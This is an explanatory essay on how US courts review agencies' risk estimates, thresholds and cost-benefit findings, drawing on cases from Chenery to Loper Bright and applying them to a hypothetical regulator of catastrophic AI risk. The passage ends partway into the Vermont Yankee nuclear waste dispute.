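# Judicial Review of Agencies' Risk Thresholds and Cost-Benefit Findings, and the Record an AI Regulator Would Need

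## How federal courts review an agency's reasoning

The U.S. Congress rarely writes a numeric safety limit into law. It usually passes a statute that sets a goal, such as safer cars or cleaner air, and leaves a federal agency to set the number by rule. Companies that must obey the rule can ask a federal court to strike it down, and so can people who think it too weak. The judges ask whether the agency had the power to act, followed the required procedure, and reasoned from the evidence to its decision. They do not decide whether the number is the best one available. Disputes about risk are mostly about the agency's reasoning. An agency that set a limit on catastrophic risk from advanced AI models would have to answer the same questions without accident statistics for the harms in question.

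Federal courts review agencies' reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which both houses of Congress passed unanimously after long argument over the New Deal agencies. The Act is short and leaves much open. Beck (2023), in *Connecticut Yankee in King Rehnquist's Court*, cites an estimate that judges made about ninety percent of American administrative law, so an account of the subject must also cover court decisions.

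### From statute to judgment

An agency has only the powers a statute gives it, and the statute's wording determines what the agency must show. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Labor Department to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible".

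The agency normally turns such a mandate into a rule through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a notice that names its legal authority and either gives the text of the proposed rule or describes the issues. It then takes comments from anyone interested, usually in writing, and issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, as the APA requires. The APA also provides for formal rulemaking, which involves trial-like hearings with cross-examination. In 1973, the Supreme Court held that a statute requires formal rulemaking only if it uses nearly the APA's own words, and hardly any statute does.

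By the time an agency issues a final rule, it has gathered studies, written its own analyses and received public comments. These make up the record, and a court normally reviews the rule using only that record.

Congress often specifies which federal court hears a challenge. Many challenges to health and safety rules go straight to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, or D.C. Circuit. Section 706 of the APA requires judges to set aside a decision if, for example, the agency exceeded its statute or the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves whether an agency exceeded its statute and owe no deference to the agency's reading of it. When they review whether a decision was arbitrary, they are still supposed to defer to the agency's judgment within its powers. Bolinder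 (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, warns against merging the two inquiries, because a judge who asks only whether the agency's reading of the law was reasonable restores the deference that *Loper Bright* ended.

Some statutes, including the workplace safety act, replace arbitrary-and-capricious review with the nominally stricter "substantial evidence" standard, which requires evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Davis, in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law*, doubts that the difference matters much in disputes about risk assessments, because a judge looking for a clear error of judgment under arbitrary-and-capricious review ends up asking whether the agency had an adequate factual basis, which is nearly the same test.

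When an agency loses, the court usually sends the decision back to the agency to reconsider (remand). The court may leave the rule in force in the meantime or cancel it (vacatur).

### The agency's own reasons

The principle that a court judges an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave comes from a dispute over preferred stock. The managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize it. Under the plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it made the managers surrender the shares for roughly what they had paid. It based this order on duties of fairness that it believed courts had already established.

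In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts had not established the duties on which the SEC had based its order. The SEC might have defended the order under the statute it administered, but it had not done so, and the Court would not do it for the agency. The SEC then reached the same result based on the purposes of the statute and its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld that order in 1947. Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the majority, restated the principle that a court must judge a decision solely by the grounds the agency invoked, and that the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that judges don't have to guess.

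Under *Chenery*, an agency's lawyers cannot fix a badly explained rule by supplying better reasons in their brief. But if the agency loses, it can adopt the same policy again with better reasons.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) tied the principle to the record before the agency. Congress had barred federal money for highways through public parks if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane interstate through Overton Park in Memphis that would have destroyed 26 of the park's 342 acres, and he published no findings on why other routes were unsuitable. When local citizens and conservation groups sued, the government responded with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalizations. He held that the APA did not require the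 Secretary to make formal findings, but that a trial judge had to review everything that was before the Secretary when he decided, and might have to call officials to explain the decision.

Marshall also wrote that a judge should ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgment. The inquiry into the facts is to be "searching and careful", but the standard of review is "a narrow one", and judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. Judges can therefore apply the standard strictly or leniently.

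### How the hard look developed

Through the 1950s and 1960s, judges mostly left agencies alone. Then Congress began to regulate much more. According to a lecture published by the D.C. Bar, there were 182 new regulatory laws and 24 new agencies between 1966 and 1981, compared with 58 laws and 8 agencies in the previous two decades. Much of the resulting litigation went to the D.C. Circuit.

The best-known statement of the "hard look" comes from *Greater Boston Television Corp. v. FCC* (1970), a D.C. Circuit case about a television license. The Federal Communications Commission had refused to renew the license of a Boston station, WHDH, and had given the channel to a competitor. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that courts should step in when "danger signals" suggest that an agency has not taken a hard look at the main problems. If a court is satisfied that the agency did, it should uphold the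 decision even if the judges would have decided differently, and Leventhal's court upheld the FCC's. Leventhal used "hard look" for the agency's own examination of the problems, but lawyers later came to use "hard-look review" for the judges' close scrutiny of the agency.

Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the technical material to tell whether the agency had done its job. His colleague David Bazelon, the chief judge, considered judges "technically illiterate" and wanted them to order hearings instead, where the parties could cross-examine the agency's witnesses. In 1978 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed one of Bazelon's decisions in *Vermont Yankee*, a nuclear power case, and held that courts may not add procedures to those the APA requires. Leventhal's side took this as a ruling about procedure alone and kept reviewing agencies' technical reasoning closely. Beck argues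 that they misread it and that the Supreme Court meant to stop judges from adding demands about either procedure or reasoning. Beck may well be right about the 1978 opinion, but the D.C. Circuit did not adopt that reading. It still expected agencies to disclose the data behind a proposal and to answer the important comments, neither of which the text of the APA plainly requires.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit reviewed an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that limited lead in gasoline. Makers of lead additives attacked EPA's evidence that lead from exhaust gets into people's blood. The majority examined that evidence study by study, including calculations of how much airborne lead the body absorbs, surveys of city populations, two clinical experiments, and a hypothesis that small children swallow lead in street dust. None of the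 population surveys could control for lead in food, and the judges conceded that these surveys might not have justified the rule on their own. They still upheld the rule, requiring that EPA's conclusion have "a rational basis in the evidence", whether or not they agreed with it.

### Estimate, threshold and cost-benefit finding

A decision about risk can contain different kinds of findings. A risk estimate is a finding about how likely a harm is and how large it would be. A risk threshold is a number that separates the risk a regulator will accept from the risk it will not. A cost-benefit finding is a conclusion that a rule's benefits justify its costs.

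Davis describes an asbestos case, *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), in which the judge had to separate the estimate from the threshold. The Labor Department had lowered the limit on asbestos dust in workplaces from five fibers per milliliter of air to two, but had given employers four years to comply, and unions sued over the delay. The department had to estimate how much extra disease four more years at five fibers would cause, and its experts disagreed. An assistant surgeon general expected no significant increase in asbestosis, while a researcher at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine saw no justification for any level above two fibers. Judge Carl McGowan concluded that nobody could yet make a precise prediction. He considered the choice of a limit and a date under those conditions a policy judgment, close to what a legislature does, and thought it made no sense to demand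 factual proof of it. He did require the department to identify the considerations behind its choice.

A court can ask whether the evidence supports an agency's estimate, but it does not apply a scientist's standard. Davis notes that many toxicologists accept a result only if chance would produce it no more than 5% of the time, but in the lead case the judges let a reasonable hypothesis about street dust count in the rule's favor. When an agency sets a threshold, the court asks whether the statute allows that threshold and whether the agency explained its choice. The Clean Air Act let EPA act against additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the D.C. Circuit read this to mean that EPA assesses the risk and may act if it finds the risk significant. More studies can improve the assessment without settling how much risk is significant.

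A cost-benefit finding includes the agency's risk estimate, so a gap in the reasoning about risk is also a gap in the reasoning about cost. The Supreme Court faced this problem in a 1983 case about seatbelts.

### The passive-restraint rule and its repeal

Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) begins with the 46,300 Americans who had died in motor vehicle accidents the year before. The Department of Transportation had required seatbelts in all new cars under a 1967 standard, but too few people wore them, so it turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. The two types were the airbag and the automatic seatbelt, which stays attached to the door and moves into place by itself.

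The rule that followed took about 60 notices. The department proposed passive restraints in 1969 and by 1972 had required them for the front seats of cars built after August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead install belts with an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring it or accepting it as a way to comply. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist those devices too. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it within months as Modified Standard 208, which was to apply to large cars starting in model year 1982 and to all new cars by 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety agency, estimated in 1977 that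 passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year.

NHTSA had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981, carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99%, and owners would be able to detach most of these belts easily and leave them detached permanently. Andrew Lewis, Secretary of Transportation in a new administration, had already reopened the rule because of the car industry's economic difficulties, and NHTSA repealed it in October 1981.

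NHTSA argued that with detachable belts in nearly every car, it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even 5 percentage points. It did not claim that the technology had failed. Compliance would cost about $1 billion, and NHTSA feared that people who paid for a device that did little would turn against safety regulation in general. State Farm and an association of other insurers sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them in 1982, and the carmakers and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

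### The four grounds

The carmakers argued that repealing a rule is like declining to issue one, and should get the lighter review that courts give to inaction. White disagreed. The statute mentioned "establishing" and "revoking" a standard together, and an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment, so it must give a reasoned analysis for the change. Later cases worked out how much analysis is required. White also refused to equate the test with the minimal rationality that an act of Congress needs to survive a due process challenge. *Restoring Reason* (McKarcher 2012) traces the demand for "reasoned analysis" to Leventhal and credits *State Farm* with legitimizing this form of hard-look review.

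White then set out when a rule is normally arbitrary and capricious. It is so if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence it had; or
- decided something so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

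White did not go through the list item by item, but the facts are easy to match to it. On airbags, all nine Justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still regarded as effective. The agency's statement of reasons did not discuss that option. In court, the repeal's defenders offered their own reasons, including the difficulty of installing airbags in small cars and the likelihood of a public backlash, but under *Chenery* these came too late. They also invoked *Vermont Yankee*, treating a duty to consider airbags as an extra procedure. White replied that he was prescribing no procedure and did not expect agencies to examine every conceivable alternative. But airbags were one of the two main ways to comply with the standard that NHTSA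 was repealing.

White did not find that the agency had relied on a forbidden factor. The agency could consider cost, though Congress had meant safety to come first. White came closest to such a finding in a passage that Bolinder quotes. He wrote that the carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost, and that their preference for a weaker device was no reason to give up the standard.

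White called the belts a closer question, and here the vote was 5-4. The evidence on the record came from drivers of cars that already had automatic belts. In Volkswagen Rabbits, use was 34% with manual belts and 84% with automatic ones. In Chevrolet Chevettes from 1978 and 1979 it was 34% and 72%. NHTSA thought these figures poor guides to a national mandate, because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. White let the agency discount them, as a matter for its experts. (General Motors had dropped the interlock from the 1980 Chevettes, and use was still 70% against 31%, but the majority left that in a footnote.)

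Once NHTSA had set the surveys aside, though, it had no direct evidence that the rule would fail either. It had also overlooked that a manual belt must be fastened on every trip, while an automatic belt that someone has reattached keeps working until someone detaches it again. NHTSA's own surveys indicated that forgetfulness and inconvenience kept more people from wearing belts than opposition did, and between 20% and 50% of motorists wore them at least some of the time. For those people, inertia would now favor belt use. White said that the agency had to apply its expertise to the question of whether use would rise, without saying that it would.

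NHTSA's explanation for rejecting continuous belts was the one that most plainly conflicted with the evidence. These belts do not detach, but they spool out far enough for a person to climb free. NHTSA rejected them together with the ignition interlock because, it said, people would fear being trapped and would resent the device. Yet in 1978 it had concluded that occupants could easily get out of such a belt, and a continuous belt, unlike the interlock, does not stop a car from starting.

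White, writing for the majority, accepted the agency's view of the facts and faulted the conclusions it drew from them, but he did not find its reasoning implausible.

### "Substantial uncertainty"

The repeal's defenders also argued more broadly that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule will work is reason enough to repeal it. The D.C. Circuit had gone nearly to the opposite extreme. It found "not one iota" of evidence that belt use would rise by less than 13 percentage points, the increase needed to justify the standard's cost, and held that the repeal could stand only if the agency had a good justification for refusing to seek more evidence.

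White took a position between the two. An agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainty, and it does not need direct evidence for its conclusion, since the available data often don't settle the question. Eighteen days earlier, in *Baltimore Gas*, the same Court had upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption about a danger that nobody had observed. But an agency must do more than recite the words "substantial uncertainty." It has to explain the evidence it has and connect that evidence to its choice, and generally it should also say why it is acting before searching for more. Because the data nearly always have gaps, an agency without such a requirement could cite one to defend almost any decision about safety.

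The gap mattered because the benefits depended on how many more people would wear seatbelts. Nobody disputed that seatbelts save thousands of lives when worn, or that benefits on that scale would easily justify the cost. NHTSA's objection to the $1 billion cost depended on the same prediction about use, so White told the agency to reconsider its judgment about costs when it revisited that prediction.

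Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, would have upheld the repeal for detachable belts. He agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it abandoned airbags and continuous belts, so the disagreement was narrower than the vote suggests. He thought the agency had adequately explained that detachable belts would increase use somewhat, but not enough to justify their cost, though he called the explanation "by no means a model." The political background did not trouble him, because a newly elected administration may weigh costs and public resistance differently, provided it stays within the statute. Bolinder agrees with Rehnquist about the belts, since the agency had a motive it could explain and had not acted on a whim. The majority and the dissenters accepted the same test but disagreed about how much an agency must say about the considerations that weigh against a prediction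 it is entitled to make.

The case went back to NHTSA, which brought back Standard 208 with a four-year phase-in beginning on September 1, 1986. According to the Justice Department, the standard let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, including detachable ones. State Farm sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit in September 1986. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987, according to a later Justice Department brief.

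## Establishing what the statute requires the agency to find

In the seatbelt case, the parties disputed NHTSA's reasoning but mostly agreed about its task. Congress wanted safer cars, and the agency could consider cost. In many disputes about risk, the parties also disagree about what the statute requires the agency to find. One statute may require a limit that protects health whatever the cost, while another may require the agency to show that regulation is worthwhile overall. An agency that makes the wrong finding can lose even if its evidence is good. In 2015, for example, EPA lost a case about power plants even though its own figures put the rule's benefits at several times its cost.

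### Health, adequate protection and significant risk

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national standards for common air pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety." When EPA tightened the standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997, truckers, other businesses and several states sued, arguing partly that it should have considered cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act bars EPA from considering cost when it sets these standards. Justice Antonin Scalia noted that other sections of the Act mention cost expressly. He found it implausible that Congress would have used words as modest as "requisite" and "adequate" to let EPA consider so important a factor.

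The D.C. Circuit had found a different fault. It thought that the Act, as EPA read it, contained no principle for choosing one level of pollution over another, and so unconstitutionally gave away Congress's power to legislate. Scalia disagreed. He wrote that "requisite" means sufficient but no more than necessary, and that Congress does not also have to specify how much of a harm is too much. Justice Stephen Breyer added in a separate opinion that protecting health does not mean eliminating all risk. EPA can consider how severe the effects are, how many people they reach and how uncertain the estimates are. It must then choose a number and defend it on health grounds alone.

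EPA itself recently attacked this arrangement. In 2024, under President Biden, it lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9, and Kentucky and other challengers sued. After the D.C. Circuit heard argument that December, the Trump administration asked the court to vacate the rule, which would have spared EPA from repealing it through a new rulemaking, according to Vargas (2026), *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. EPA now argued that it had unreasonably failed to consider costs, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Kentucky v. EPA*. The commentary *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock* lists a further argument, that a statute excluding cost and feasibility would be an unconstitutional delegation. The court unanimously rejected these arguments and upheld the limit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection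 Agency* (2026). In a petition published by the Kentucky Attorney General, challengers have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether EPA may ignore cost and feasibility when it revises a standard ahead of the regular five-year cycle.

The Atomic Energy Act excludes cost from some safety decisions but not others. Nuclear plants must "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public," and another provision lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) go further to "minimize danger to life or property." In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that seemed to let it weigh cost whenever it ordered changes, called backfits, at plants that already had a license. The D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a challenge brought by the advocacy group of that name. The court held that the NRC must secure adequate protection regardless of cost, and may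 weigh cost only for safety beyond that level. It did not equate adequate protection with zero risk.

The NRC rewrote the rule along those lines, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in 1989, although the NRC still had not defined adequate protection in general terms and planned to judge it case by case. Plant owners can object to the cost of a requirement only if it goes beyond adequate protection, so where the NRC draws that line matters a great deal to them.

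The workplace safety act requires an additional finding before the Labor Department sets any limit. The department had lowered the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. In the *Benzene* case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the lower limit because the department had not found that exposure at the old limit posed a "significant risk." The lead opinion, for four Justices, derived this requirement from the act's definition of a standard as "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment."

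Other statutes allow an agency to consider cost but don't require it. One provision of the Clean Water Act requires power plants' cooling systems to use the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact." In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this language allowed EPA to compare costs and benefits. In 2014 the Court let EPA consider cost in deciding how much pollution a state must keep from crossing into neighboring states, although Congress had referred only to "amounts" that "contribute significantly" to those states' air pollution. Some statutes name the economic factors an agency must consider. The securities laws, for example, direct the SEC to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation.

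Courts have read "adequate" in the Atomic Energy Act to exclude cost and "best" in the Clean Water Act to allow it, results that would be hard to predict from a dictionary. The judges relied on the surrounding provisions and on what Congress had done elsewhere in the same statute, so an agency has to read its statute the same way before it decides which studies to commission.

### *Michigan v. EPA*

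When Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act's program for toxic air pollutants in 1990, it put most large polluters under the program automatically. It treated power plants differently because they faced other new requirements, including a program against acid rain, that might reduce their toxic emissions. EPA had to study the health hazards that would remain and then regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary." EPA completed the study in 1998 and made the finding in 2000. It later tried to withdraw the finding and lost in court. In 2012 it reaffirmed the finding and issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit emissions of mercury, arsenic, acid gases and other pollutants.

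EPA took the position that cost was irrelevant to the finding. It considered regulation appropriate because the emissions posed serious health risks and controls were available, and necessary because the Act's other requirements had not removed those risks. An executive order also requires a cost-benefit analysis for major rules, so EPA published one alongside the standards. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), gives the figures:

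| | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Cost to power plants | $9.6 billion |
| Direct benefits, from less toxic pollution | $4 million to $6 million |
| All benefits, including ancillary ones | $37 billion to $90 billion |

Ancillary benefits are gains from reducing pollutants other than the ones a rule targets. The equipment that captures toxic pollutants also captures fine particles and sulfur dioxide, and those reductions accounted for most of the rule's monetary benefits. The rule cost at least 1,600 times its direct benefits, but its total benefits were roughly four to nine times its cost. Both estimates leave out harms that EPA could not express in money.

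Twenty-three states and many industry groups challenged the rule. A D.C. Circuit panel upheld it, but Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented because he thought it unreasonable to ignore cost when deciding whether to regulate. In 2015 the Supreme Court agreed with him, 5-4.

Scalia, who wrote *Whitman*, also wrote the majority opinion here. He called "appropriate" a "broad and all-encompassing term" that naturally includes every relevant factor, and cost is nearly always relevant. "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good," he wrote. He also found support in a neighboring provision, which required EPA to study mercury emissions and the cost of controlling them. EPA had argued that Congress mentioned cost elsewhere in the Act but not here, the kind of argument that had succeeded in *Whitman*. Scalia answered that an express reference to cost covers only cost, while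 "appropriate" covers many factors, including cost.

The government's lawyers also argued that EPA could leave cost until later, when it set the emission limits. Scalia compared this to deciding that buying a Ferrari is appropriate without considering the price, because you plan to think about cost when you choose the sound system. EPA also had not given this reason in 2012, so under *Chenery* it could not rely on it in court.

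Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that an agency should almost always consider cost. But she thought the majority had ignored nearly everything EPA did after the initial finding. EPA had sorted plants into categories and set minimum standards based on what the best-performing plants already achieved. Those plants had to compete in the market, so the standards reflected what plants could afford. EPA could go beyond those minimums only after considering cost. Kagan instead compared EPA to a driver who decides, before checking prices, that worn brake pads need replacing, knowing there will be time to shop around.

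Kagan was right that an agency can't estimate the cost of standards it hasn't written, and EPA hadn't written any when it made its finding in 2000. Her point is weaker for the 2012 decision, when EPA reaffirmed the finding and issued the standards together, and already had a cost estimate. EPA could have cited that estimate and found, in the alternative, that regulation was appropriate even if cost had to be considered. Because EPA declared cost irrelevant, the Court did not treat the estimated $37 billion to $90 billion in benefits as a reason for the rule.

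The majority did not require EPA to conduct a formal cost-benefit analysis that assigns a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage. It let EPA decide, within reason, how to account for cost. It also left open whether EPA could count ancillary benefits when deciding if regulation is appropriate. The result of a strictly monetary comparison depends entirely on whether those benefits count, so both the rule's supporters and its opponents could still expect to win.

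The Court's opinion can be read narrowly, as a ruling about the word "appropriate," or broadly. The *Michigan v. EPA* comment emphasizes passages in which Scalia wrote about reasonable regulation in general, and suggests that courts might require agencies to consider cost under any statute that does not clearly rule it out. An agency with a vague safety mandate would then have to discuss cost or show that Congress had excluded it, as Congress had in the statute at issue in *Whitman*.

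### The finding under later administrations

The Supreme Court did not vacate the standards, and in April 2016 EPA found that regulation was still appropriate and necessary after considering cost. The first Trump administration reversed this finding in May 2020. According to an EPA fact sheet (2023), the administration had weighed the costs against "certain benefits". The comparison centered on the few million dollars of direct benefits. EPA left the standards in place, so power plants were still subject to limits that the agency no longer considered appropriate and necessary.

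The Biden administration restored the earlier finding. EPA explained in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) that the 2020 method had given too little weight to the large volume of toxic emissions and to harms that do not yet have a dollar value. It was particularly concerned about developing fetuses and communities that depend on local fish. EPA also concluded that its 2012 cost estimate had been far too high, mainly because plants installed fewer controls than expected and paid less for them.

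The 2023 finding shows how an agency can prepare for an undecided legal point. EPA preferred to weigh all the advantages and disadvantages without converting everything into money. Under that method, it concluded that regulation was appropriate even if the only benefits counted were reductions in toxic pollutants, and that the ancillary benefits strengthened the case. It then used a formal cost-benefit comparison as a separate basis for the same conclusion. A court could have rejected the use of ancillary benefits, or the formal comparison, without necessarily overturning the finding. EPA admitted that its preferred method involved judgments on which reasonable people could differ.

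The 2023 finding is still in force. In 2024 EPA used it as the background for stricter standards, and in February 2026, under the second Trump administration, it repealed most of the stricter requirements. In a footnote to the repeal, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), EPA states that it is not reconsidering the 2020 or 2023 finding. The dispute is now about another part of the program, EPA's later reviews of its standards. Within eight years of setting standards, EPA must assess the health risk that remains under them. Separately, at least every eight years, it must review the technology and revise the standards "as necessary."

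EPA now cites *Michigan* as a reason to regulate less. Because broad terms such as "necessary" call for attention to all relevant factors, it argues, it can compare the cost of a stricter standard with the risk that the standard would remove. Where the remaining cancer risk is below 1 in a million, it gives cost additional weight. Its 2020 assessment had put the highest lifetime risk from coal-fired plants at 0.3 in a million, and EPA concluded that the tighter limit on metals was unnecessary. (For coal- and oil-fired plants taken together, the same assessment had found a maximum of 9 in a million, so the result depends on which plants the agency groups together.)

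Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, considers this a break with earlier practice. EPA had previously kept the technology review separate from the review of health risks, including under the first Trump administration. Opponents of the repeal told EPA that its reading was not the best reading of the Act and that 93% of the industry already met the 2024 limit. EPA protected itself by also arguing that the limit cost much more per pound of pollution removed than the agency had accepted in earlier technology reviews, a ground that does not depend on the new reading.

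The analyses behind the two rules also treat benefits differently. In its 2024 analysis, EPA estimated that from 2028 to 2037 the rule would have compliance costs of $790 million, health benefits of $260 million from less fine-particle and ozone pollution, and climate benefits of $130 million. These monetized benefits were about half the cost, and EPA also justified the rule by reductions in mercury and other metals that it could not value in money. In the 2026 analysis, as Hart-Curran describes it, EPA counted $670 million in compliance savings but, citing uncertainty, put no money value on any harm to health or the climate. It did so although it expected the repeal to raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that groups of nonprofits and states have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit.

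### What *Loper Bright* changed

The judges in that case will have to decide what "necessary" means without deferring to EPA. When the Supreme Court decided *Michigan*, courts still followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency whose statute was unclear about cost could therefore usually choose whether to consider cost, and a later administration could choose differently. EPA lost in *Michigan* because the majority found its reading unreasonable even under that lenient standard.

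*Loper Bright*, a challenge to a rule that made herring fishermen pay for onboard monitors, ended *Chevron* deference. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the APA requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves, though they may still consider the agency's view. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain good law, so *Entergy* still lets EPA compare costs and benefits when it regulates cooling systems.

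Roberts also accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress left a choice to the agency. Sometimes Congress does this expressly. One law he cited requires nuclear operators to report any "substantial safety hazard," as the NRC defines it by regulation. Congress can also do it with a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable," and Roberts cited *Michigan* and the power plant provision as an example. In these cases a judge determines the limits of the agency's authority and then applies arbitrary-and-capricious review to what the agency did within them.

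The Court applied this division in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Federal law requires a "detailed" statement of a project's environmental effects, and the Surface Transportation Board had written more than 3,600 pages about a proposed railroad in Utah. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board should have written more about the oil drilling and refining that the railroad might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed because the D.C. Circuit had deferred too little to the Board. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges decide what "detailed" means, but that the agency has broad discretion over which details a particular report needs.

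Bolinder agrees with *Seven County* but warns against applying it too widely, because the environmental law in that case only prescribes a procedure. When the fishermen's case returned to the D.C. Circuit, the government argued that judges determine the best reading of "necessary and appropriate" in the fisheries law, while the agency decides which measures are necessary and appropriate in a given program. Bolinder objects that the second point cancels the first, since the agency could then do almost anything under such a clause. He makes the same objection to a 2025 ruling against fishermen in a companion case, where a federal judge in Rhode Island relied partly on the clause giving the agency "a large degree of discretionary authority."

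Bolinder prefers the Eighth Circuit's approach in *Zimmer Radio v. FCC* (2025), a case about limits on broadcast station ownership. The court interpreted "competition" for itself, found that Congress had left it to the Federal Communications Commission to decide how much competition to consider, and reviewed that decision deferentially. But it gave the agency no deference on the meaning of "modify" and rejected the agency's reading. Bolinder concedes that the ruling on competition is a close case, which some readers will see as deference on the meaning of a word.

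### Whether "acceptable risk" is a question of law

Suppose Congress told an agency to keep the catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models at an "acceptable" level, and the agency set the limit at one chance in a million per year. A company argues that one in ten thousand is acceptable too. The agency gets deference only if the judges treat this as a dispute about the agency's judgment rather than about the meaning of the statute.

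There is a good argument that what counts as an "acceptable" risk is a legal question. "Acceptable" is a word in a statute, just as "detailed" is, and somebody has to determine its limits. Bolinder imagines a law that lets EPA require a "reasonable number" of cleaning devices on a smokestack, where the industry normally uses five to ten. Demanding one million devices would plainly exceed the agency's authority, while demanding twenty would be a harder case. Even then, he thinks a judge must decide what "reasonable" permits, without deferring to the agency, before asking whether the agency chose sensibly. A judge who took this approach would determine the range of risks that "acceptable" can cover and might find one in a million outside it. The *Benzene* decision offers some precedent. Its lead opinion concluded that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk, and that the Labor Department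 could regulate only significant risks.

One argument for treating it as policy is that no dictionary or neighboring provision will supply a probability. "Acceptable" is much like the flexible words that Roberts listed in *Loper Bright*. How much risk to accept is also a question of degree, like the amount of competition in *Zimmer Radio*, and the answer depends on predictions that an agency is better placed to make. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court interpreted "requisite" itself but left EPA to decide how much pollution to permit. The D.C. Circuit likewise held that the NRC could not consider cost in defining "adequate protection," but did not tell it how safe a reactor must be.

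These cases mostly support dividing the question between judges and the agency. Judges decide which factors the agency may consider, for example whether "acceptable" allows it to count the cost of compliance or the benefits of the technology. The agency then chooses the numerical threshold, and judges review its reasons with deference. Bolinder's objection to the government's position in the fisheries case has less force here, because the fishermen disputed whether the agency had a particular power at all, while a company that wants a looser threshold concedes that the agency may set one. But his smokestack example shows that a difference of degree can become large enough to raise a question of authority, and judges have no agreed way to tell when that happens.

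Congress could remove much of the doubt by having the agency define "acceptable risk" by regulation, as Congress did with "substantial safety hazard." Without such a clause, the agency should explain why its reading of the term is the best one and state whether it would choose the same limit if a court read the term differently. For example, if the agency believes that cost is irrelevant, it can still estimate the cost and find that the limit would be justified if cost were relevant. EPA had the figures for such a finding in 2012 but did not make one.

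## Defending an assumption about a danger nobody has observed

Whichever finding a statute calls for, the agency has to estimate a danger, and for some dangers there are no past cases to count. The longest-lived waste from nuclear reactors stays toxic for at least 250,000 years, and nobody has watched a burial site for that long. Every reactor adds to the waste, so the NRC had to make an assumption about leaks each time it licensed one, and it assumed there would be none. The dispute over that assumption began in 1971 and reached the Supreme Court twice. The second decision is still a leading authority on how far judges should trust an agency's predictions.

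### A zero in a table

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects before it takes a major action, such as licensing a reactor. The Act is procedural, so an agency that has considered and disclosed the harm may still go ahead.

In 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, tried to raise the problem of waste when the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant applied for its operating license, but the licensing board refused to hear evidence on it. An appeal board agreed, calling the effects speculative and remote, and said they should be considered later, when waste facilities were licensed. NRDC answered that the plant would already have produced the waste by then.

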